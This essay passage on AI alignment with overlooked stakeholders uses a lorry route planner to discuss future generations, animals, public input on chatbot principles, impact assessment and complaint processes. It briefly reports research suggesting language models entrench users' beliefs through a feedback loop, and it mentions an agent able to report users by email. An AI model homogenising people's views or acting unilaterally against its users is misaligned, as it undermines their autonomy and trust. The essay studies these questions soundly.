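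Their claim that people build preferences also seems truer of some preferences than others. Kanwal and Tran themselves report that choosing changes people's preferences most when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, and that abstract values are fairly persistent. In the kidney study, people often reversed hard choices but rarely reversed easy ones, which fits this pattern. Some framing effects may also be errors in measuring a preference that already exists.

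A model can get a preference wrong only if the person already has one. The care home's residents disliked being woken at four in the morning long before anyone asked, so a planner that puts their loss at 2 instead of 8 is wrong. But they may never have considered whether they would accept a few night lorries in exchange for a new bus stop. The way the company asks could help create their answer, so it should ask more than once, in different words, before entering a number.

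## People not yet born and others who cannot be asked

The care home's current residents may have no settled view on night lorries, but the company can ask them again, which it can't do with the people who will live there in 2090. Its choice of route can still affect those future residents, because developers put warehouses, junctions and housing where the lorries go.

Such long-lasting decisions raise three difficulties. Some effects reach living people through a chain of events too long to follow. Others reach people not yet born, whose values nobody knows yet. A decision can also change which people come to exist. Better forecasting helps with tracing effects and helps a little with future values, but the problem of who exists would remain even if we could predict everything.

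### Effects too long to trace

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't yet foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In its first month, the lorry company could rewrite its planner in an afternoon, but the lorries haven't yet disturbed anyone's sleep. Ten years later, the company has received many complaints, but it also has three warehouses on route A, which make the route harder to change.

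The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that if the right action is the one with the best total effects, we have almost no idea which actions are right. He reasoned that almost anything we do slightly changes when other people do things, including when they conceive children. A child conceived at a different moment is a different person, who will have different descendants. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and Adolf Hitler turns out to be one of her distant descendants. The effects we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of everything that follows from an action.

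An obvious reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. We can split the case for route B into two parts:

expected advantage of B = known advantage + expected difference in unknown effects

Suppose that route B has a known advantage of 4 units over route A, but also gets a driver home ten minutes later, so she has a different child from the one she would have had under route A. Either child might grow up to do 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, but we have no more reason to expect the good from one than from the other. The expected difference between the children is therefore zero, and B is still ahead by 4. The unknown effects cancel only in expectation, and the actual difference between the two children's lives could be enormous.

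Lenman rejected this reply, partly because he doubted that ignorance alone justifies treating possibilities as equally likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the reply for simple cases like this one, where any good effect we can imagine from one option is just as plausible for the other. But she argued that it fails in cases of what she called complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to expect better long-run effects from one option, other reasons to expect worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would help other people and that it would harm them.

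Suppose route B might attract new businesses to the north of the town. The long-run effect is a gain of 50 units if they pay for better services and a loss of 50 if they mainly bring traffic. The evidence puts the probability of the good result between 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody can narrow it further. The expected long-run effect is then between −10 and +10. B is otherwise 4 units better than A, so its total advantage is between −6 and +14. The planner can't set the long-run effect to zero just because it is uncertain, since a probability below 0.46 would make A the better choice.

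So a planner can ignore unknown effects when it has no reason to expect them to favour either option. If it has reasons on both sides, it needs to look for more evidence. A study of similar towns might raise the lower end of the range from 0.4 to 0.5, which would be enough to justify choosing B. The planner also doesn't need to predict who will live beside the road, only that somebody will.

### What later people will value

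Even if the company knew that 200 people would live beside the road in 2300, it might not know what they would want. In *Authenticity, Meaning, and Alienation* (2025), Stefan Riedener argues that we don't know what would be good for people in the far future. He assumes that a good life consists of several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and that these take different forms in different societies. He also assumes that far-future lives will differ from ours in ways we can't know.

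Riedener uses this to argue that we may care less about far-future people than about our contemporaries. A planner could accept that it knows very little about far-future people and still reject that conclusion about how much they should count.

Adopting a simpler theory of what makes a life go well doesn't remove the need to predict what future people will enjoy. If only pleasure matters, the planner can know that the enjoyment of people in 2300 is good without knowing what they will enjoy. But to choose between building them a park and a concert hall, it still needs to know which one they will enjoy.

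A better reply is that basic needs are stable. Our distant ancestors could not have imagined friends meeting in a video game, but they also wanted company. Later people will presumably still need food, safety and some kind of social life. Knowing this is enough for some decisions. A company that buries leaking drums of solvent above a town's water supply can't excuse itself by saying that tastes change. But knowing people's basic needs gives little help to a town choosing between a library and a wood.

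Jae, an independent scholar, doubts that even our categories will last. Each generation develops its own language and symbols for its own problems, so later people will ask questions that we lack the concepts to understand. How we picture them also depends on when we live. Much of today's writing about future generations expresses guilt about the environment. Jae suggests that people in the eighteenth century might have pictured their descendants as the bearers of moral progress, and that people who knew nothing of the planet's limits might have envied their descendants' wealth.

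His argument is convincing for ideals and institutions, but much less so for physical health. Lead will harm a child's brain whatever her society thinks about childhood. The problem is also smaller for the near future, since many of the people who will be alive in 2060 are alive now, and the company can ask them.

### When the decision changes who exists

Derek Parfit set out the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a community can conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. But the policy also affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

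Take one person alive today and one person born 300 years from now under each policy. The numbers stand for how good each life is:

| Person | Conserve | Deplete |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alive today | 9 | 10 |
| Anna | 9 | Never exists |
| Ben | Never exists | 4 |

Most people, including Parfit, think depletion is the worse choice, even though it seems to be bad for nobody. The person alive today gains from it. Ben has a life worth living and would never have existed under conservation. Anna, who would have been born instead, never exists, so she can't suffer a loss.

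The weighted sum from the lorry example requires a number for every party under every option, and this table has two blanks. If the planner counts only people who exist under both policies, it compares 9 with 10 and depletes the resources. If it fills the blanks with zeros, conservation scores higher, with 18 against 14. But then creating more people always raises the total as long as their lives are worth living. If depletion led to three people like Ben instead of one, it would score 22 against 18, although each of them would be much worse off than Anna.

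The Nash product that Levine and colleagues use has a similar problem, because it also needs a fixed list of people. The outcome depends on what the community will do by default if not everyone agrees. If the default is to deplete its resources, and non-existence counts as zero, Ben loses 4 from conservation and would veto it. If the default is to conserve them, Anna would veto depletion.

A planner can avoid much of this by listing positions instead of individuals. "Whoever lives here in 300 years" scores 9 under conservation and 4 under depletion, with no blanks. Parfit proposed a similar principle for cases where the same number of people will exist either way. It says an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The lorry planner already lists positions, since it includes the care home without naming the residents. But listing positions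 doesn't help when options lead to different numbers of people, because the planner still has to decide whether an extra happy person makes an outcome better, and no forecast can answer that.

### Stand-ins for future people

Preference data require somebody to make a choice, and people who don't exist can't make one. This is worse than the ordinary problem of missing data. Peng and colleagues could test their digital twins by putting the same questions to the real people. Nobody can check a simulation of someone born in 2150 until long after it has influenced the decision. So planners have to use substitutes, and each one depends on an assumption:

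| Substitute | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Present people's guesses | Later people will want much the same things as we do |
| An appointed representative | The representative knows what later people need and won't use the role for other ends |
| People who play a future generation | Taking on the role gives them knowledge as well as concern |
| Forecasts of later judgements | Later people will be fair judges of a decision that helped to shape them |
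| Models trained on past moral change | Values will keep changing in the same way, and for the better |

In the 1990s, the futures researcher Allen Tough tried to work out what later generations would ask of us. As Jae describes it, he imagined five people living on four continents several decades from now, and asked students around the world to play the same role. He then wrote a letter from the future with seven recommendations, including a sustainable environment and the elimination of nuclear and biological weapons. Jae objects that Tough assumed later people would want what people wanted in the 1990s. The objection is fair, but the letter still has some use, because most of us can be fairly sure that our descendants won't want a nuclear war. The method is weakest at identifying wants that a thoughtful person today wouldn't already think of.

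A government can also appoint someone to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review what they do but can't overrule them. An official with a permanent post can follow a decision for years, unlike a one-off survey. But future people can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong, and others may speak in their name for bad reasons. Jae gives an example from a 1947 debate in Canada's House of Commons on repealing a law that restricted Chinese immigration. The Liberal member John Gibson called for tolerance towards the Chinese, but said that Canadians had a responsibility to later generations to "keep this Canada white". Many of the people he claimed to speak for, some of whom have Chinese grandparents, would have been appalled.

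The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed Future Design, an approach in which some participants in a decision represent an imaginary future generation. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested it with a laboratory game in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three took turns choosing between two options. One paid the group more but reduced what later groups could earn, while the other, sustainable option paid less but left later groups' earnings intact. In some groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. Of those groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the others.

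That is a large effect for a small change in procedure. But the participants knew that the later groups wanted money and exactly how much each option would cost those groups. The game therefore tests whether people will give weight to interests they already understand, not whether role-play helps them discover others. Some of the effect may also come from participants following the experimenters' instructions.

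Saijo and his colleagues have also tried the approach on real decisions. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, two groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, and two others imagined living there in 2060. The two kinds of group set different priorities, then negotiated a joint plan. This shows that the role changes what people argue for, but we can't yet know whether the residents of 2060 will agree with the people who spoke for them.

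Paul Christiano has suggested forecasting later judgements with prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events. Traders could bet, for example, on whether people in 2045 will think that we did too much or too little about climate change between 2015 and 2025. They would have a reason to set their own wishes aside, because they make money only by predicting correctly.

But traders would have to wait a long time for their payout. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 40 today for a certain payment of 100 in 19 years, so the price would understate her confidence unless the market paid interest. To compare two policies, the market would need separate bets on each, and only the bets on the adopted policy could pay out. The people who judge the policy in 2045 will also have grown used to its results and, as with a nudge, may approve of it for that reason.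 People judging a policy 200 years later would owe their existence to it.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of benchmarks built from nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that imitate the writing of different centuries. In one task, a system has to keep up with values as they change from one century to the next. In another, it has to predict the next change. In a third, the system's outputs influence the people whose values it is trying to learn. Qiu and colleagues tested simple methods that either keep updating on new data or extend past trends.

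The simplest way to extend a trend is to add the last change to the latest value:

next value = latest value + (latest value − previous value)

If support for a reform rises from 30% to 50% in a century, a linear extrapolation predicts 70% after another century, 90% after two, and an impossible 110% after three. More flexible methods can avoid this mistake, but there are still very few centuries of data to fit them to.

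The great advantage of this approach is that researchers can check its predictions against what happened next. But the historical models were built from Llama 3, a modern language model whose training data already covered the abolition of slavery, so their success at predicting the nineteenth century from the eighteenth could partly come from recall. The texts also come from people who could write and whose work survived, which leaves out most people who lived in those centuries. And a trend in what people believed can't show whether the change was an improvement, because that requires a separate moral judgement.

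The feedback task may be the most important of the three. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues argued that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again from what users write, which could entrench current views. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' conversations after new GPT models were released. This fits the hypothesis, though other changes around then, such as a different mix of users, could also have contributed. If the hypothesis is right, a model's forecast of future values could help make itself come true.

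### Animals and people who cannot state a preference

Animals can't answer surveys either, but unlike future people, they already exist. A hen shows signs of pain, avoids some places and returns to others, and researchers can measure her injuries and stress hormones. This is evidence about her interests, and some of it can correct a human guess. In 1965, a British government committee advised against fine wire floors in battery cages because it thought they were uncomfortable. When Hughes and Black (1973) let hens choose, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended.

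Such experiments cover only what researchers can put in front of a hen. She can choose between two floors, but can't compare a modest reform next year with a ban on cages in ten years. Most evidence about animals doesn't rank options. Raised stress hormones show that something is wrong, but not how much space a hen would give up to fix it. Someone has to convert these signs into utilities, and the result depends on the method. Much the same is true of babies and of people with advanced dementia, although someone with dementia may have told her family years ago what she wanted.

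Including so many parties also makes decisions harder. In a 2019 article on conservation, Treves, Santiago-Ávila and Lynn argued that people have ignored the interests of nonhumans, young people and future generations for too long. Palmer and Fischer replied that these groups have interests that conflict deeply, both between groups and within them, and that a policy that tries to consider them all is therefore likely to end in political gridlock.

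How serious this is depends on the rule for combining interests. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. If everyone has a veto, the proposal has a 35% chance of passing with ten parties and about a 0.5% chance with fifty. A weighted sum of interests always produces an answer, but large groups can outweigh small ones. If a town has 10,000 people and 100 million insects, and each insect counts for one thousandth of a person, the insects have ten times as much weight as the people. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books that argue for giving much more moral consideration to many animals and artificial entities, raises a similar concern about future AI systems that might be numerous and have interests opposed to ours.

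Even the number of affected parties can be unclear. Attfield (2019), in *Futurity, selves and further organisms*, asked Treves and colleagues how they would count plants as individuals. A grove of aspens may look like thousands of trees but share a single root system. He also asked how their proposal deals with the non-identity problem and with the limits on predicting what later beings will need. Conservationists therefore face all the lorry planner's difficulties, with many more parties to consider.

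Contractualism has particular trouble with parties who can't negotiate. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, develops the psychological theory behind the proposal for AI discussed earlier. The theory treats many human moral judgements as shortcuts for working out what people would agree to if they bargained. In this account, the parties can walk away before they agree, but none can back out alone afterwards. Future people can't walk away from what we leave them or stop us from breaking a promise to them.

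Bargaining power makes the problem worse because, in the standard theory, a party with more to lose from a deadlock gets a smaller share. Future people could lose a great deal and have nothing to threaten us with. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power are still owed basic rights. They also leave open who takes part in the bargain, for example whether children get a say when their parents decide who will collect them from school, or whether other countries do when one country sets its limits on carbon emissions.

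Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues' theory has trouble explaining a wider range of ordinary moral judgements than they admit, including judgements about animals and future generations. He also thinks that rival theories can explain more than they allow. This seems plausible for animals at least. A theory that counts suffering directly can easily explain why people object to kicking a dog, because it doesn't require the dog to agree to anything.

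Levine and colleagues replied to Lloyd and the other commentators in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026). They accepted that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and used the commentaries to revise and extend it. The dispute is about how people think, so it doesn't determine what an AI system should do. But if bargaining can't account for people's concern for their descendants and for animals, a system that reasons only by simulating bargains will probably misrepresent the values of people who have that concern.

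Contractualists can appoint a trustee to object on behalf of a party who can't speak, a possibility that T. M. Scanlon considered in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). This allows an animal to be included in the agreement, but the trustee still has to find out what the animal needs. She can do that for a hen by observing it in the barn, but for someone born in 2200 she has to rely on the substitutes described above.

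### Keeping options open

If nobody knows what later people will value, it may be best to let them decide. Collingridge drew a similar conclusion from his dilemma. Since we can't foresee a technology's effects, he recommended choosing technologies that people can still change after widely adopting them.

Economists have worked out what this flexibility is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an irreversible project should face a stricter test if waiting would bring new information. Suppose the lorry company wants to build a depot on a disused railway line, which nobody could restore afterwards. The depot would be worth 6 units to people now and 6 to later residents. There is a 50% chance that later residents will value the line as open land at 20 units. Otherwise it will be worth nothing to them unless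 they build on it.

| What later residents want | Build now | Preserve the line for ever | Wait and let them choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open land | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| A depot | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 12 | 10 | 13 |

Building now is better for the town than preserving the line for ever. Waiting is better than both, because later residents can choose the better use once they know what they want. But if the chance that they will want open land is below about 43%, the town should build now.

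This calculation includes only uses that somebody has thought of. Jae describes how Francisco Mojica began studying strange repeated sequences in the DNA of salt-tolerant microbes in 1993. Later researchers studied them for other purposes, including making better yogurt and defending against biological weapons. In 2013, researchers discovered that the same system could edit genes, and it became the technology known as CRISPR. Jae uses the story to show how later generations give new meaning to earlier work. The story also suggests that estimates like the one for the railway line tend to be too low, since nobody in 1993 could have included gene editing.

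But waiting leaves present people worse off. In the example, they lose the 6 units the depot would have given them, while later residents gain an average of 7. If the depot would have brought jobs to the poorest street in town, the people on that street go without those jobs so that somebody else can choose later. The option may also disappear while the town waits. Neighbours who have walked their dogs along the line for 20 years will see a depot as a loss, so later residents won't choose as freely as the table assumes.

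A town also cannot keep every option open. If it protects the line, it gives up the neighbourhood that might have grown around the depot, along with the people who would have been born there. Somebody has to decide which possibilities to protect, and that decision depends on present values just as much as the decision to build does. Gibson, for example, wanted to preserve a white population for later generations.

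The case for caution about irreversible choices still holds despite these objections, and it is strongest when waiting does little harm and the possible loss is permanent. But a planner should score waiting the same way it scores the other options, rather than treating it as neutral, and it should count the people who would have worked at the depot among those affected.

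## Finding and correcting the errors

The lorry company can look for mistakes in its stakeholder model before it uses the planner, while the planner is choosing routes, or after the lorries have started running. Checking earlier can prevent more harm, but the company has better information later, once people know how the planner's routes have affected their street.

### Assessing the impact before use

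In an impact assessment, an organisation studies whom a project will affect, and how, before committing to it. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar process for developers of AI and other data-driven systems. A team first surveys the setting, defines the project's scope and works out who has a stake in it. Its members then reflect on how their own backgrounds affect what they notice, before deciding why and how to involve people. How much involvement a project needs depends on its context, scale and potential impact.

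The lorry company's team might find the care home by walking both routes. They might also realise that none of them has lived beside a busy road. They could send the home a letter or spend an evening there. Leslie and colleagues warn that members of a community rarely all have the same interests, so the team shouldn't rely on the home's manager, who leaves at six and never hears the night lorries.

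This process can find affected people the AI system overlooked and correct mistakes about what people value, but it can't determine how much weight each person's interests should get. Its findings will go out of date unless the team repeats it.

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking even earlier, while a system is still only an idea. A team should compare how well the system would have to perform to be useful and safe with how well it could realistically perform. A voicemail transcript with a few errors is still useful, for example, but a court transcript needs precise wording. Saxena and colleagues drew up seven charts of risk factors from 774 examples of AI, including 261 cases of harm. They argue against leaving problems until later, because trying to remove bias from a system can make it worse if the data is severely biased.

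Errors are tolerable in the voicemail example because the person reading the transcript can spot most of them. A neighbour affected by a route planner can't see its errors, so a team should demand better performance when mistakes affect third parties. The charts may also miss some kinds of harm, because the cases came from incident databases and published research, which leave out unreported harms, and the outsiders who commented on the charts were academics, data scientists and designers.

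Advice of this kind is easier to find than evidence that it changes designs. Saxena and colleagues tried their charts on six case studies but didn't follow development teams to see whether they built something different. They do mention early systems for predicting child maltreatment, where criticism of the serious consequences of errors led to a shift towards lower-risk, preventive tools, but that shift didn't result from an assessment at the start.

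Participation is likely to have more effect when affected people can refuse. Jauhar and colleagues cite India's 2013 land acquisition law, which requires a social impact assessment in collaboration with all affected families. If the land is for a private company, 80% of those families must consent, which gives the company a reason to listen to objections. But a project can go ahead even if the other 20% lose far more than everyone else gains. Families who live on a plot of land are also much easier to list than the people a route planner or chatbot might affect.

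### Public input on how chatbots behave

AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but haven't given them a veto. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had 1,002 US adults help write principles for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how the AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

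The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded a request for the AI to report illegal activity, because changing a chatbot's principles couldn't enable it to do so. An agent with an email account could now make such a report, so that decision is out of date.

Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

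score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would just miss it. If group A contains 90% of the participants, and everyone in it supports a statement that only half of group B supports, then 95% of people agree with the statement but it scores only 0.5. The score therefore protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but not a smaller one, and it doesn't reflect how much anyone has at stake.

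Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles. One used the public's, and the other used a set Anthropic had already published for Claude. About half the concepts overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. On a standard test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories. The two models did about equally well on tests of maths and language, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

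The experiment by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that public input can change a model, because everything else about the training was the same. It is weaker evidence that the model served people better, because the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely it followed its principles. The model's answers to opinion surveys were also 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

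OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US. All could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about them. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave.

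People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The rules leave room for interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied them, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

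*OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary by LLMBase, reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported two changes that OpenAI didn't adopt. It rejected more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and it postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

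The refusal may have protected third parties. Participants judged each answer in isolation, so nothing prompted them to think about voters who might receive thousands of tailored messages. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend asking people directly about particular values and telling them about the trade-offs. Doing so might have brought those voters to mind.

But the refusal also shows that OpenAI has the final say. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from several departments approve the final text. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier exercises because their participants also provided input but had no power over the final model.

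### Whom the organisers invite

The organisers of both exercises also decided who could take part. Huang and colleagues screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But AI systems can also affect the other 42%.

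If the company invites people at random, it may still learn almost nothing about the few who would lose most, even if the sample represents the town perfectly. Suppose the town has 20,000 people, and those who would lose most are the 40 in the care home. A random sample of 1,000 would include two of those 40 on average, with about a 13% chance of including none. Even if two took part, they would have only 0.2% of the votes.

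A larger sample would include more residents, but they could only answer the questions the organisers had thought to ask. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses. We can learn a lot from this about people's general worries, but very little about how a particular system might affect residents of a particular street.

To hear from the residents, the company has to invite them specifically, so it has to know that the route would affect them. If it doesn't, it could ask every participant who else might be affected, then invite those people too. A shopkeeper whose mother lives in the home would probably mention the residents. The company could also publish its list of invited groups so that anyone could point out an omission.

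### Asking while the system is in use

No assessment will find everyone, so a planner should remain uncertain about whom it has missed and what people value. Suppose it is considering a plan worth 2 units to everyone on its list. There is a 30% chance that a neighbour who isn't on the list would lose 10. Asking her costs 0.5, and the planner would drop the plan if it turned out to harm her. Its three options are worth:

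- Act without asking: 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1
- Drop the plan: 0
- Ask first: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.9

The planner should ask as long as the penalty for asking is less than 1.4, because the answer could change its decision.

A planner that kept only its best guess would miss this opportunity. It would treat the neighbour's expected loss of 3 as certain, calculate that the plan was worth −1, and drop it, even though there was a 70% chance that the plan would harm nobody.

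The best choice also depends on how likely the harm is:

| Chance that the neighbour would lose 10 | Act | Drop | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Act |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.4 | Act |
| 30% | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | Ask |
| 80% | −6 | 0 | −0.1 | Drop |

Asking is best when the chance is between about 6% and 75%. The first row shows a planner that never considers that it might have missed someone. It effectively gives the neighbour a probability of zero, so asking about her seems to waste 0.5 units.

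Being uncertain about the people on its list doesn't help the planner find the neighbour, who isn't on it. If its model leaves open whether the shops would gain 4 units or 6, the planner has a reason to ask them. But it values a question by averaging over the possibilities in its model. If none of them includes the neighbour, looking for her can't appear to improve the decision, however good the estimates for the shops and drivers become.

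The list of affected people therefore needs an entry for anyone it may have missed. The company could use past experience to estimate the probability that the list omits someone. If 6 of its last 20 route changes harmed someone who wasn't on the list, 30% would be a reasonable starting point. Asking a language model to list stakeholders could suggest where to look for others who might be affected.

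The planner also has to ask someone who knows the answer. Suppose it asks the company's dispatcher, who would overlook harm to the neighbour half the time. The planner would then go ahead with a harmful plan 15% of the time, so asking would be worth

0.7 × 2 + 0.15 × (2 − 10) − 0.5 = −0.3

This is worse than dropping the plan. The same problem arises if the planner lets the dispatcher decide. She can bring her knowledge and authority to the decision, but she may know no more about the street than the planner does.

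A chatbot often has even less information. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows how someone will use its output. The Model Spec's guidance for agents favours reversible actions that are in proportion to the task, though models should balance this against completing the task quickly and effectively.

Reversible actions can provide information too. Suppose the planner tries the plan for a tenth of the planned time, and the neighbour is certain to complain if it harms her. The company would then stop after a net loss of only 0.8, so the trial would be worth

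0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.16

This is better than asking first, although any harm from the experiment falls on the neighbour. But if she cannot complain, the company will take her silence to mean that all is well and continue, so the plan is worth −1 again.

### Notice, complaint and appeal

To complain, the neighbour first has to learn that a planner sent the lorries and who runs it, a step that Shi and DiFranzo found missing from some documents about AI agents. The company would need to give her certain information and keep records to support it:

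| Step | What the neighbour needs | What the company needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The fact that a planner changed the route, and the name of the company | Which streets each decision affects |
| Complaint | A contact, and a way to identify the decision, such as the lorry's number and the time | Which decision led to each journey |
| Review | An explanation of what the planner assumed about her street | The list of parties, the figures, the options and the planner's version at the time |
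| Appeal | A second reviewer with the power to change the decision | The first reviewer's findings and reasons |

Notifying people is the hardest step, because the company can't write to someone it doesn't know about. It can instead send a letter to every address near a new route and put a phone number on its lorries. Similarly, an AI agent that emails strangers or edits shared files could identify itself, its operator and the action it has taken.

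The law may not help the neighbour much. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but only those that use their personal data. A planner that uses only maps and delivery times may hold no data about her. Jauhar and colleagues describe a more generous approach in India's Forest Rights Act, which gives affected communities two levels of appeal if they think an institution has wrongly rejected their claims.

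Complaints can reveal people the system overlooked, wrong figures and values that have changed since the last survey, but they are a poor measure of how many people a decision harms. Suppose a company's new route harms 40 residents and 10 shops, and one in ten residents complains compared with half of the shops. The company receives four complaints from residents and five from shops, although it has harmed four times as many residents as shops. It should therefore treat each complaint as a reason to investigate, and not judge the harm to each group by the number of complaints it makes.

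Complaints also come too late to prevent the first harm, and an appeal can't restore a demolished building. Animals and people not yet born can't complain at all. A trustee could complain on their behalf, but only if she received the notice.

### Following norms and roles

These corrections are all meant to improve a system's understanding of particular people. The proposal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would make the system depend less on that understanding. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

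One argument for this is that a person's preferences change and can conflict from one context to another. Another is that trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences requires too much computation and gives people reasons to misreport what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also separates judgements about a particular norm from overall preferences. Current training methods tend to mix the two. For example, a rater may recognise that one answer is more honest and still prefer the flattering one. A developer who wants an honest assistant should ask her which answer is more honest.

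Norms can protect people a system has no information about. If a town bans heavy lorries between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., a planner that obeys the ban will let the residents of a care home sleep even if it has no record of the home. The town may have adopted the ban after years of complaints, in which case the ban reflects information from people the planner has had no contact with. But a planner that maximises deliveries may still wake the residents by scheduling forty lorries for 6:01 a.m.

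Norms can also preserve old exclusions. Suppose the town chose its lorry routes in 1960, at meetings that only property owners attended, and put them through streets where tenants lived. A planner that followed the rules perfectly would keep sending lorries down those streets. Worse, the company could defend itself by saying it had obeyed the rules.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* answers this by requiring all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards. The tenants had no part in the 1960 rules, so those rules wouldn't qualify. But somebody still has to decide who the relevant stakeholders are, so the list can still be incomplete when people write the rules. This is some improvement, because a town can spend months consulting people about one rule but not about each of a thousand routes. The disadvantage is that anyone the town overlooks will lose out on every route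 the rule covers.

Norms offer less guidance in new situations. A ban on heavy lorries doesn't cover a fleet of small delivery robots that rattle over the cobbles at four in the morning. The planner could treat the robots as permitted or consider why the town adopted the ban, which would still mean working out what the residents value. OpenAI accepts that its own rules have this limitation. It compares them to a written constitution, which needs further rulings because nobody can anticipate every case. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on how well they reason about human values.

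In the robot example, the planner should take the ban as evidence that people in the town mind noise at night. It could run the robots during the day instead of exploiting the gap in the rule, while the company asks people along the route about night deliveries. The town could then decide whether to extend the ban.
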